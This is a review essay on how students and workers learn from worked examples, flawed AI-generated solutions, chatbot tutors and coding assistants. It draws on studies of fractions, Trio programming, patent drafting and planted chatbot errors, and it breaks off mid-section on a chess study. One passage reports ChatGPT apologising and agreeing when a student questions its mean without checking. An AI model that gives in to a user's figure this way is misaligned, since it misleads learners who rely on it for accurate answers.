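Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, had one group of students solve algebra problems while another studied a solved problem before trying each similar one. The second group finished practice much sooner. On a test, they were faster and made fewer errors on similar problems but had no advantage on problems with a different structure. The usual explanation is that searching for a method takes up the attention a beginner needs to notice the pattern.

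In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked a few college students to think aloud while studying solved mechanics problems. Those who later did best on new problems had explained many more of the steps to themselves and had noticed more often when they did not understand one. Better students may simply explain more, so in 1994 Chi and other colleagues ran an experiment to test whether explaining improves learning. Eighth-graders prompted to explain each sentence of a passage on blood circulation learned more than classmates who read it twice.

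Worked examples lose their advantage over problem solving as learners gain knowledge. *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments in which trade apprentices learned more from worked examples as beginners, but more from solving problems after further training. Kalyuga and colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. A learner who already knows the method gains little from reading it again and misses a chance to practise recalling it.

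Students can also learn from incorrect examples. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, cite experiments in which students understood concepts better after studying incorrect solutions, usually beside correct ones. The benefit was clearest when prompts made students explain the critical features. Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, found that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems improved transfer for learners who already knew a fair amount. Learners who knew little did better with correct solutions only, or when the researchers marked the error for them.

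### Reading, explaining and criticising a solution

The table shows a correct solution to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) next to an invented example of what a language model might generate, which contains a mistake that schoolchildren often make.

| Step | Correct solution | Generated solution |
|---|---|---|
| First bracket | 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12 | 10/12 − 3/12 = 7/12 |
| Second bracket | 6/10 + 1/10 = 7/10 | (3 + 1)/(5 + 10) = 4/15 |
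| Product | 7/12 × 7/10 = 49/120 | 7/12 × 4/15 = 28/180 = 7/45 |

A student who only reads the three-line generated solution could miss the mistake in the second line. The first line is right and the last follows from the other two, so she could recheck the multiplication and find nothing wrong.

Explaining each line to herself makes her give a reason for it. For the first bracket, she might say that sixths and quarters can both be cut into twelfths, so ten pieces minus three leaves seven. That reasoning fails on the second bracket, because the solution adds fifths and tenths as if they were the same size. But self-explanation exposes the error only to someone who knows why the correct method works. A student who thinks of a fraction as two separate whole numbers will easily explain the line by saying that you add the tops and then add the bottoms.

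To criticise the solution, the student looks for a reason to reject it. The quickest check is size. The second bracket adds something to 3/5, so it can't equal 4/15, which is less than 3/5. She can also estimate the answer, since a little over a half times 0.7 is about 0.4, while the solution's 7/45 is about 0.16. Then she has to find the first wrong line, explain why it fails and correct it. If she also asks why anyone would write that line, she may see that it treats the tops and bottoms separately, which is right for multiplying fractions but wrong for adding them. A programmer who questions generated code instead of running it does the same kind of work.

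### Grading the model's work

Generated solutions contain far fewer mistakes than they did when Pardos and Bhandari had to screen them in 2023. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked 3,617 messages that LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, had drafted for British school students, and found five factual errors. The evidence that people learn from such examples is more limited and comes mainly from the short trials by Pardos and Bhandari and by Kumar and colleagues.

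Dickey and colleagues ran a much longer experiment on criticism. In spring 2025, 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University did six homework assignments. Each had three ordinary exercises and a harder fourth that ChatGPT-4o had consistently failed in the researchers' earlier tests. For the fourth exercise, half the students designed an algorithm, proved it correct and analysed its running time. The other half gave ChatGPT a set prompt and graded its solution, explaining any errors or omissions. The groups swapped roles halfway through the semester, and friends who worked together always had the same role.

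Students got higher homework marks while they were grading ChatGPT's solutions, but neither group did significantly better on the midterm, the final exam or the exam problems that matched the homework. The matched problems are a better test of the difference than the final, since everyone had done both kinds of exercise by then. The fourth exercise was also worth only 10 of 100 points on each assignment. So students can apparently swap some problem solving for criticism without learning much less, but finding fault with a solution does not teach more than attempting the problem. Dickey and colleagues suggest prompts that push students beyond spotting the bug, such as requiring them to explain why a step fails and propose a correction.

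### Writing a hint before seeing the model's

Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had tried the problem first. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026) tested a similar order with students criticising code. In September 2023, 97 graduate students in an online data course at the University of Michigan twice compared a correct program, usually their own, with a similar but faulty one by a past student. They then wrote a hint to help that student without giving away the solution. Some worked alone, some could click to see a hint by GPT-4, and some had to write their own hint before seeing GPT-4's and revising theirs.

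| Condition | Hints that found no mistake | Median time, first week | Average on final test (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 11 minutes | 5.70 |
| GPT-4's hint on request | 25% | 12 minutes | 4.75 |
| Own hint first, then GPT-4's | 12.5% | 28 minutes | 5.67 |

Students who wrote first and then revised produced significantly better hints than those with no AI, but they could see GPT-4's version while revising, so hint quality measures their performance with help. On the unaided test at the end of the course, they did no better than the group without AI. The students who could call up GPT-4's hint at any time scored about 0.5 SD lower than the group without AI, but with 20 people in each of those two groups, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18 across all three groups). The test results cover only 55 students, partly because a misprint in the syllabus led some to think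 the test was optional.

The hints themselves are better evidence of how a model's answer influences the students who criticise it. GPT-4's 25 hints were of mixed quality, by design, and none earned the top mark on the researchers' seven-point scale. Students in both AI groups were told that the hints might be wrong or incomplete, yet they struggled to find any mistake that GPT-4 had missed. Most did not notice that a program rounded its output to five decimal places when the assignment forbade rounding. One student had spotted a mistake alone, then deleted the correction from the revised hint, perhaps because GPT-4 had not mentioned it. About 39% of the students who wrote first made their hints worse in some respect when they revised, for example by giving away the full solution.

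### Notes beside a chatbot

Taking notes is less demanding than writing hints, but students still have to select and rephrase. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues) tested note-taking in seven English secondary schools between March and July 2024. The 344 students in the analysis, aged 14 and 15, each read two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. Every student studied one passage with a chatbot running GPT-3.5 turbo. For the other passage, some students took notes without a chatbot, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage, and nobody told them there would be a test three days later.

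The table shows how much better students did on that test than they did with the chatbot alone.

| Part of the test | Notes alone | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the passage | 0.44 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Comprehension | 0.38 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Free recall | 0.21 SD | −0.02 SD |

Adding notes to the chatbot therefore helped a little, and the gains only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.040 for facts and 0.048 for comprehension). Notes without the chatbot helped about three times as much. This second comparison is less reliable because different students took notes with and without the chatbot, but it suggests that the chatbot replaced some of the work that makes notes useful. Note-takers spent about a minute longer, but adjusting for this did not change the differences. The experiment had no group that only read the passages, so it cannot show whether the chatbot was better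 or worse than plain reading.

The students, in contrast, rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, and 42% preferred it, compared with 27% who preferred notes. Among students who had tried the chatbot both with and without notes, half of the reasons for leaving out the notes were that the chatbot did the work for them.

### Teaching a simulated pupil

A learner can also act as the teacher by instructing a teachable agent, a program that plays a pupil. In *Betty's Brain*, an early system, students taught a character by drawing a map of how ideas connect. With a language model, they can explain in their own words instead. *Chrysalis* (2025) cites research in which free explanation worked better than choosing ready-made sentences, although choosing was faster.

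A language model is hard to use as a pupil because it can already solve the problem. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model only instructed to act as a beginner drifts towards expert replies. In the fractions example, such a pupil might answer that 3/5 + 1/10 is 4/15, then accept a vague correction and supply the common denominator itself, so the learner would not have to explain anything.

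Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI*, avoided part of this problem by having GPT-4o deliberately write an English sentence that misused a word the learner did not know well. The learner corrected the sentence and then spent three minutes explaining the correction to GPT-4o, which asked questions as a beginner would. Ten university students each learned some words this way and others without a language model. They remembered more of the words they had taught when tested three and seven days later.

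Ten people are too few to show the size of the benefit, which varied widely among them. One student's score was 60 percentage points lower with the simulated pupil, and he called the sessions stressful. Students who typed longer explanations tended to gain more, which fits the research on self-explanation but could also reflect motivation. Several students complained that GPT-4o kept asking the same questions.

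### Mistakes planted in a chatbot

In most of these tasks, students knew they were looking for mistakes, but in ordinary study nobody warns them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Their 177 participants, college students and other adults, had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report problems using a button on each reply, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

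Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, despite the bonus for reporting. Participants whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. These scores measure assisted performance, since participants could consult the chatbot, but Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered people's confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so exposure to errors was not fully random, and the size of the loss is less certain than in a randomised trial.

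Feedback that is always wrong may be less harmful than feedback that is wrong half the time. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), 252 learners worked through 12 mathematics problems. The researchers randomly gave them language model feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or gave them no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always right and those whose feedback was always wrong both gained significantly more than learners with no feedback, but those whose feedback was wrong half the time did not. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused and spent longer on the problems, and the researchers think these learners noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves.

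That reading fits the earlier research on wrong examples, but the test reused a few identical questions immediately after the lesson, and each group had only about 63 people. The group may also have been too small to reveal a modest gain from half-wrong feedback, so the result doesn't show that such feedback teaches nothing. Neither experiment resembles a current tutor. The human tutors found a factual error in about one in 700 of LearnLM's messages. At that rate, a student would be less likely to look for errors, but they could mislead her only occasionally.

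Errors can also be part of a lesson. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a course in which school students build their own chatbots. Whenever a student's instructions are vague or inconsistent, a hidden program rewrites the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong. This guarantees that students meet convincing errors, though it could teach them that a well-written prompt prevents errors, which is only partly true.

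### Warnings and prior knowledge

Chatbots often display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of such a warning against real errors. In an upper-year database course at a Canadian university, 199 students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor handled the question badly, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. This happened even though they began the session sceptical, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7.

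For about half the students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). It probably helped, but the result comes from one question in one class, and the researchers expect the effect to wear off as students get used to the reminder. Students also didn't welcome having to check, and one wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

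A warning can also change students' behaviour without making them faster or more accurate. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told some of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo that their algebra tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes. The fox did not use a language model, and its hints were always right. Students who saw the warning asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75 for the others) but made about as many errors and took about as long. Many students missed the final test because of class cancellations, so the researchers report no learning results. The increase in hint requests also doesn't show that students checked the hints they received.

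Changing the chatbot's replies has had mixed results. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other sources more. When the chatbot sounded unsure in every reply, learners could not use its tone to tell which replies were wrong. Fewer of them adopted its wrong answers, but their learning did not consistently improve.

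Learners usually need something to compare a reply with before they can tell it is wrong. In one conversation in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gives the mean of some scores as 11, and the student, who already has another figure, asks, "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT apologises and agrees. Many of Li and colleagues' participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they knew, which doesn't work for anyone who knows little or has learned something wrong. Participants with less prior knowledge also lost more on the practice problems when they met errors. In the mathematics experiment, learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback, although prior knowledge did not significantly change how much they gained.

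Tiffany Li therefore suggests that students use chatbots only after they have first encountered a concept, for instance to prepare for a test. This conflicts with the research on worked examples, because beginners gain the most from complete solutions, even though they are the least able to check them. Teachers can avoid the conflict by checking examples before beginners see them and giving examples with unmarked errors only to students who already know the method.

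## Programming with a language model, in class and at work

In pair programming, which predates language models, two people share one computer. The driver types, while the navigator reads each line as it appears, looks for mistakes and thinks about what comes next. They swap every few minutes, so both practise writing and reviewing. Working with a language model is somewhat like pair programming, but nothing makes the programmer and the model swap roles, so the programmer may practise only one.

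### Human pairs

Suppose two beginners are writing a function that averages a list of test scores. The driver types a line that divides the sum of the scores by the number of scores. The navigator asks what happens if the list is empty, and the driver sees that the program would try to divide by zero. The navigator has to read the line closely to ask that question, and the driver has to understand the question to fix the line. Both also have to explain their reasoning aloud, which is a form of self-explanation.

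*Empirical Studies of Pair Programming for CS/SE Teaching in Higher Education* (Salleh, Mendes and Grundy, 2011) reviewed 74 papers and found that students who worked in pairs got better marks on assignments than students who worked alone. How well a pair worked depended most on the partners' skill levels. *A Meta-Analysis of Pair-Programming in Computer Programming Courses* (Umapathy and Ritzhaupt, 2017) found that pair programming improved assignment results, exam results and the share of students who stayed in the course. The benefit was smaller for exams than for assignments, but exams are the better measure of learning because students take them alone.

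Pairs are also expensive. *The Effectiveness of Pair Programming* (Hannay et al., 2009) reports that a pair usually finishes sooner than one programmer but uses more working hours in total. A language model costs much less than a second programmer, so it is an attractive substitute if the person working with it learns as much.

### Which half the programmer keeps

In a chat window, the programmer decides how to divide the work with the model. A student who writes an averaging function herself and asks why it crashes on an empty list is the driver, and the model is her navigator. If she asks for the whole function and pastes it in, the model is the driver, and she is a navigator only if she reads the code.

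Autocomplete tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot, suggest the next few lines as the programmer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. She still writes some code, but much of her work is reviewing suggestions. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Mozannar and colleagues (2024) in which Copilot users spent about a third of their coding time double-checking and editing its suggestions.

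With a coding agent, the programmer describes what she wants, and the agent writes the files, runs the program, fixes errors and reports when it has finished. She may first see the code when it already works. The agent would probably have handled the empty list before she thought of it, which is good for the program but gives her less reason to think about division by zero.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

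The most detailed trial of how programmers learn at work, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), used a chat window. It recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code does other work while it waits. If a program fetches two records that take two and three seconds to arrive, ordinary code takes five seconds because it fetches one after the other, while asynchronous code waits for both at once and takes about three. A Trio programmer does this by opening a "nursery", a block of code that starts several tasks and ends only when all of them have finished.

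After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write a full solution if asked. The instructions encouraged them to use it. The researchers told both groups to work as fast as they could.

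Participants then took a quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and explain concepts in 14 questions worth a total of 27 points. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because programmers can easily fix syntax errors with a web search.

The group with GPT-4o scored 0.738 SD lower (p = 0.010), though with 26 people in each group, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The published figures for the loss in marks are inconsistent. The paper reports an average gap of 4.15 points out of 27 and gives it as 17%, but 4.15 divided by 27 is 15.4%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, or about 4.6 quiz points. Rounding can't explain the difference, because averages that round to 50% and 67% must be at least 16 percentage points, or 4.3 quiz points, apart. However, the text accompanying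 Anthropic's chart puts the average without AI at about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point gap. The gap is therefore between 15 and 17 percentage points. A fall from 67% to 50% is a loss of a quarter of the marks.

The assistant did not save much time either. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). This slightly understates the saving, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to GPT-4o. Earlier trials found that AI saved programmers a lot of time, including one in which developers finished a task 55.5% faster with Copilot, but the people in those trials were mostly using skills they already had. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers working on open-source software took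 19% longer with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

### Why debugging suffered most

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation that both groups read plenty of code, while people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Ten of the 12 people who ran into none had AI.

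Programmers can learn the central ideas of the library from some of these errors. To start a task in Trio, a programmer gives the nursery a function, such as `fetch`, and the nursery runs it. A beginner may write `fetch()` instead. The parentheses call the function immediately, so the nursery receives the result of the call instead of the function, and the program stops with an error. If a programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets the keyword `await`, the function never runs, and Python warns that it was "never awaited". Programmers who work out why these errors happen learn something the quiz tested, but those who paste in code that runs the first time have no reason to investigate.

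Participants with AI seem to have noticed that they learned less. The group without AI rated its own learning higher, and several people with AI wrote that they wished they had paid more attention to Trio. One said the assistant had made them feel "lazy". The Turkish students with the open chatbot, by contrast, did not notice that they had learned less.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary jobs. Participants received $150 regardless of their score, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job required it. They were also told to hurry, which gave them a reason to delegate. One participant wrote that the time limit had changed the balance between understanding and getting code to work. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last.

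Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had one to three years of experience. The trial is therefore good evidence about how competent programmers learn a new library, but weak evidence about beginners.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of people who were told not to use AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so in a second pilot after explicit warnings, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Remote studies without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because many people in their control groups are using it too.

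### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had GPT-4o into six groups by how they used it. The groups add up to 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had code generated, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
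| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had GPT-4o write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had GPT-4o fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. People without AI averaged 65% to 67%, so the more careful AI users, those in the first three rows, learned about as much as people without AI. The lower average among AI users came from the people in the last three rows.

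The patterns also match the roles in pair programming. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions drove while GPT-4o navigated. The two who questioned generated code navigated while GPT-4o drove. The people who had GPT-4o write everything did neither job and saved a few minutes. Those who typed their own code but had GPT-4o debug it scored worst, even though they took longest. Typing itself seems to have mattered little, because people who copied generated code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

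None of this shows that a pattern of use caused higher or lower scores, because participants chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who understands asynchronous code well enough to ask a good conceptual question will probably do well on the quiz anyway. The four people who kept asking GPT-4o to fix things may have done so because they were confused from the start. Shen and Tamkin also defined the patterns after watching what people did, so the scores did not test a prediction made in advance.

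The groups are too small to rank. The 86% is the average of two people, and one of them could have scored 72% and the other 100%. Those two and the four who had GPT-4o write everything all pasted generated code, but only the two went on to ask about it. A fair test of whether asking explains the difference in scores would assign programmers at random either to question the code or to move on. Anthropic likewise says that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

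### Children, students and generated code

In an early experiment, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 a set of 45 Python tasks (*Studying the Effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming*, 2023). Half the children could use Codex, an OpenAI model that turned written descriptions into code. These children completed more tasks and got scores 1.8 times as high. On unaided tests a week later, they did slightly better than the other children, though the difference was not significant. Among children who had done well on a test of Scratch, a simpler programming language, those who had used Codex did significantly better.

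Experienced programmers learned less when they generated code, but the children did not, possibly because the children had to modify each program by hand afterward. A child who had accepted Codex's program without reading it would have had trouble changing it, so the lesson forced children to swap roles, as human pairs do. The programmers learning Trio could hand in generated code and never look at it again. The experiment with children did not test this explanation, since every child did the modification tasks, and 69 children are too few to rule out a moderate loss in learning.

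University students have to decide for themselves how to use a language model. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2025), Lehmann and colleagues report two preregistered laboratory experiments in which access to a model had no overall effect on how much students learned about programming. They also examined how students used the model, both in the experiments and in data from university courses. Students who used it as a substitute for studying, for example by having it solve the exercises, got through more topics but understood each one less well. Using it as a complement, for example by asking for explanations, improved students' understanding but did not increase the number of topics they covered.

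An invented example shows how these effects can cancel out. Without a language model, a student covers six topics and could answer 70% of the questions on each, which amounts to 4.2 topics' worth of knowledge. A student who substitutes covers eight topics at 50%, or 4.0, and a student who complements covers six at 75%, or 4.5. The average for a class with both kinds of student would be close to the original, so a trial that reported only the average would miss both changes. Which student is better off also depends on the exam. Broad, shallow knowledge can be enough to pass a multiple-choice test, but it is poor preparation for the next course, in which each topic builds on the last.

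Students again chose for themselves whether to use the model as a substitute or a complement, and the analysis was exploratory. Lehmann and colleagues also found that access widened the gap between students who started with more knowledge and those who started with less. Prior knowledge may affect both how students use the model and how much they learn, which makes the comparison between types of use harder to interpret.

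In the Munich trial of Iris, Bassner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to do a Java exercise with Iris, ChatGPT or no AI. Students who used either tool scored about the same on an unaided test as those without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of 0.74 SD in the Trio experiment, where the assistant could also write the whole solution. The results may differ because the control groups learned different amounts. People without AI learned a good deal about Trio in half an hour, partly by fixing their own errors. If students without AI in Munich got stuck and learned little from the exercise, a tool that did much of it for other students would have displaced little learning.

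### Human partners and coding agents

Shen and Tamkin did not compare GPT-4o with a human partner, and leave that comparison to later research. The few studies that directly compare AI with human partners measure other outcomes. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025), Welter and colleagues compared pairs of programmers with individuals using GitHub Copilot and counted how often one partner passed on knowledge to the other. This happened about as often with Copilot, but programmers accepted its suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. Fan and colleagues (2025) compared university students who programmed alone, with a classmate or with AI. Working with AI raised motivation and reduced anxiety compared with working alone, but students paired with a classmate reported the strongest sense of collaboration.

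Neither result shows whether a model teaches as much as a person does. The lack of scrutiny is still a warning, because scrutiny is the navigator's job. A programmer can also ignore a model's remark more easily than a classmate's question about what happens with an empty list, because the classmate expects an answer. And when a human driver cannot explain a line, both partners have to work it out, whereas a model will usually have an explanation ready.

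Coding agents take over more of the work than the assistant in the Trio experiment did. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, and regard their own result as a lower limit on the reduction. Participants who used the chat window had to reread the instructions and work out what to ask, which may have taught them something, and an agent requires less of this. The prediction is reasonable for programmers who hand over the task and move on, but the experiment did not test it. An agent also finishes sooner, and a programmer could use the time saved to study the result, as the two highest scorers did. The effect on learning would then depend on whether her employer allows this and whether she has the patience for it.

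Developers have begun to add modes to these tools that put the programmer back in the role of driver or navigator. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a learning mode that leaves some of the code for the user to write and an explanatory mode that describes the agent's choices as it works. Programmers can turn these modes off, for example when they have a deadline.

### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

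Like programmers, junior lawyers learn by doing routine tasks. They learn to judge patent applications partly by drafting many of them, and a drafting assistant does some of that work. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor and colleagues (2026) tested such an assistant, a custom tool that Google had not yet released, for three months with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, the researchers randomly gave two-thirds of the lawyers access, and the rest went without until the study ended.

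The lawyers drafted patent applications from fictional inventor's notes after 10 days and again after 90. For each drafting task, the plan that Autor (2025) registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* required them to write five to eight claims, which define what the patent protects, and a detailed description of the invention. They also had to critique and mark up two sample drafts. Without knowing which lawyers had used AI, patent attorneys scored the work for legal strength, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and strategic ambiguity, which is wording loose enough to cover variations on the invention.

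Lawyers using the assistant wrote drafts that were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Drafts by lawyers with less than seven years of experience improved the most. To measure learning, the researchers had everyone do the mark-up task without AI on day 90. Lawyers who had been using the assistant scored 0.32 SD higher overall, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026). The gain was concentrated among senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors without the tool. Juniors did not gain on average, but their scores were more spread out at both the high and low ends.

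Autor told Lichtenberg that AI was a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". His explanation is that only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could learn from what the assistant produced. This resembles the finding that learners need some knowledge before they benefit from incorrect worked examples. A junior may not notice that a claim is oddly worded, whereas a senior can ask why and then keep or reject the idea.

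The evidence that seniors gained is much stronger than the evidence that juniors did not. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, 7 of them in the control group, according to a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). In a simple comparison of groups this small, the margin of error is roughly ±0.9 SD, so the juniors' true gain could be as large as the seniors', or they could have lost a good deal. A few unusual scores among the seven could also make the control group look less spread out than it really was. The trial found no sign that juniors learned more with the tool, but it was far too small to show that they learned less than seniors did.

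Dropout could also have skewed the results if the lawyers who left differed between the two groups. The plan allowed for up to 350 lawyers, but 133 joined and 91 completed everything. Google also had a strong interest in the outcome. It ran and paid for the study, employed Autor's six co-authors, and was a client of all 11 firms. According to the registered plan, the group with the tool was twice as large partly to meet Google's goals for attracting users. The blind scoring protects the comparison from the most obvious bias, and the result for junior lawyers does little to promote the tool.

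### What other workers keep

In trials of other kinds of work, experienced people did not always gain the most from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that customer-support agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained the most. Agents kept some of the gain when a software outage made the assistant unavailable, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. In a trial by Cruces and colleagues (2026), adults with less education also kept part of their gain on a later task without AI.

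Other gains disappeared when people stopped using AI. In experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025), people who used AI for emails, posts and performance reviews did no better on the next task without it. Wiles and colleagues (2024), who compare AI to an exoskeleton, found that non-technical consultants could do data analysis with it but not afterwards without it.

Whether people keep a gain may depend on what they can learn from the model's output. A support agent who sees a good reply to an angry customer can use the same words the next day, but a consultant can do a job with a data script without learning how to write another. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, tested this more directly with cover letters. People who practised with an AI tool later wrote better letters than people who practised alone, although they had put in less effort. But they did no better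 than people who had only looked at an AI-written letter they could not edit. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing a good example, and beginners can see what makes a cover letter good.

Four University of Minnesota professors (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*) ran a trial with law students to test whether using AI early in a piece of legal work weakens the reasoning that follows. Early use helped students with later work they did without AI, according to Schwarcz's interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Perhaps AI helps learning when it gives students a better grasp of unfamiliar material, so that they have more to reason with once they stop using it. The professors still warn that skills may fade with long use, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI.

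Even experienced people may lose a skill they stop practising. Scientific American describes a study of endoscopists in Poland whose abilities declined quickly after they began to work with AI. Their software picked out suspicious areas in images and did not involve a language model, and the doctors were losing a skill they already had. The senior patent lawyers, by contrast, still had to judge every draft the assistant gave them, so they kept practising the skill that the final task tested.

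### Which coding skills still need learning

Some programmers would reply that the Trio quiz tested knowledge people no longer need. Few programmers read the machine code their compiler produces, and hardly anyone regards this as a loss. If a model can write, test and repair code, a programmer may not need to know how a nursery works either. Current models are also far better at these tasks than GPT-4o was.

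Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They expect remembering syntax to matter less, so they left code writing out of the quiz. They think the other skills still matter because somebody has to check generated code by reading it, finding its errors and judging whether its design suits the job. If they are right, the widest gap in their results was in one of the skills programmers will need most when models write the code.

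Language models also differ from compilers because a request in English, unlike a program, can have more than one reasonable meaning. For example, "Fetch the records and skip any that are missing" does not specify whether the program should also skip a record when the database takes too long to reply. The model has to pick one reading, and its code can run without errors yet silently drop customers' orders when the database is slow. Tests catch this only if someone thinks to test a slow database, which a person who knows how asynchronous programs fail is more likely to do.

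This is a stronger reason to learn concepts than to learn to find bugs by hand. A programmer who knows that slow replies can cause problems can ask the model to handle them, even if she couldn't find the faulty line herself. How much debugging skill she needs depends on how often models leave errors they can't find themselves. Such errors are becoming less common, but they will probably persist longest in unusual systems and in safety-critical ones, where mistakes do the most harm.

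Even so, programmers may need to practise debugging to learn the concepts. In the Trio experiment, people seem to have learned what a nursery requires by making mistakes with it. If that is generally true, a company that drops debugging from new programmers' training would have to find another way to teach the judgement that debugging taught, such as having juniors explain a model's code to a colleague or find faults planted in it. The patent trial included too few juniors to settle whether ordinary work with AI is enough to teach it.

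Employers may not give juniors the chance to build expertise. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before it existed, and that firms now hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* similarly argues that deep expertise comes from productive struggle with hard problems. Both are arguments, not measurements, and the effect depends on how a firm uses the tool. A junior who uses it to do her work still gets corrections from a senior colleague, but she loses both the practice and the corrections if the senior uses it to manage without her.

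## When help arrives and which problem comes next

People who build tutoring software decide when it gives help and how the next problem is chosen. They can change either one without rewording the hints. The software can offer help at moments it selects or wait until the student asks. It can let the student choose the next problem, follow a fixed list, or select a problem that suits her.

### A button that shows the best move

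Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) studied the timing of help among chess players. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised at home for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

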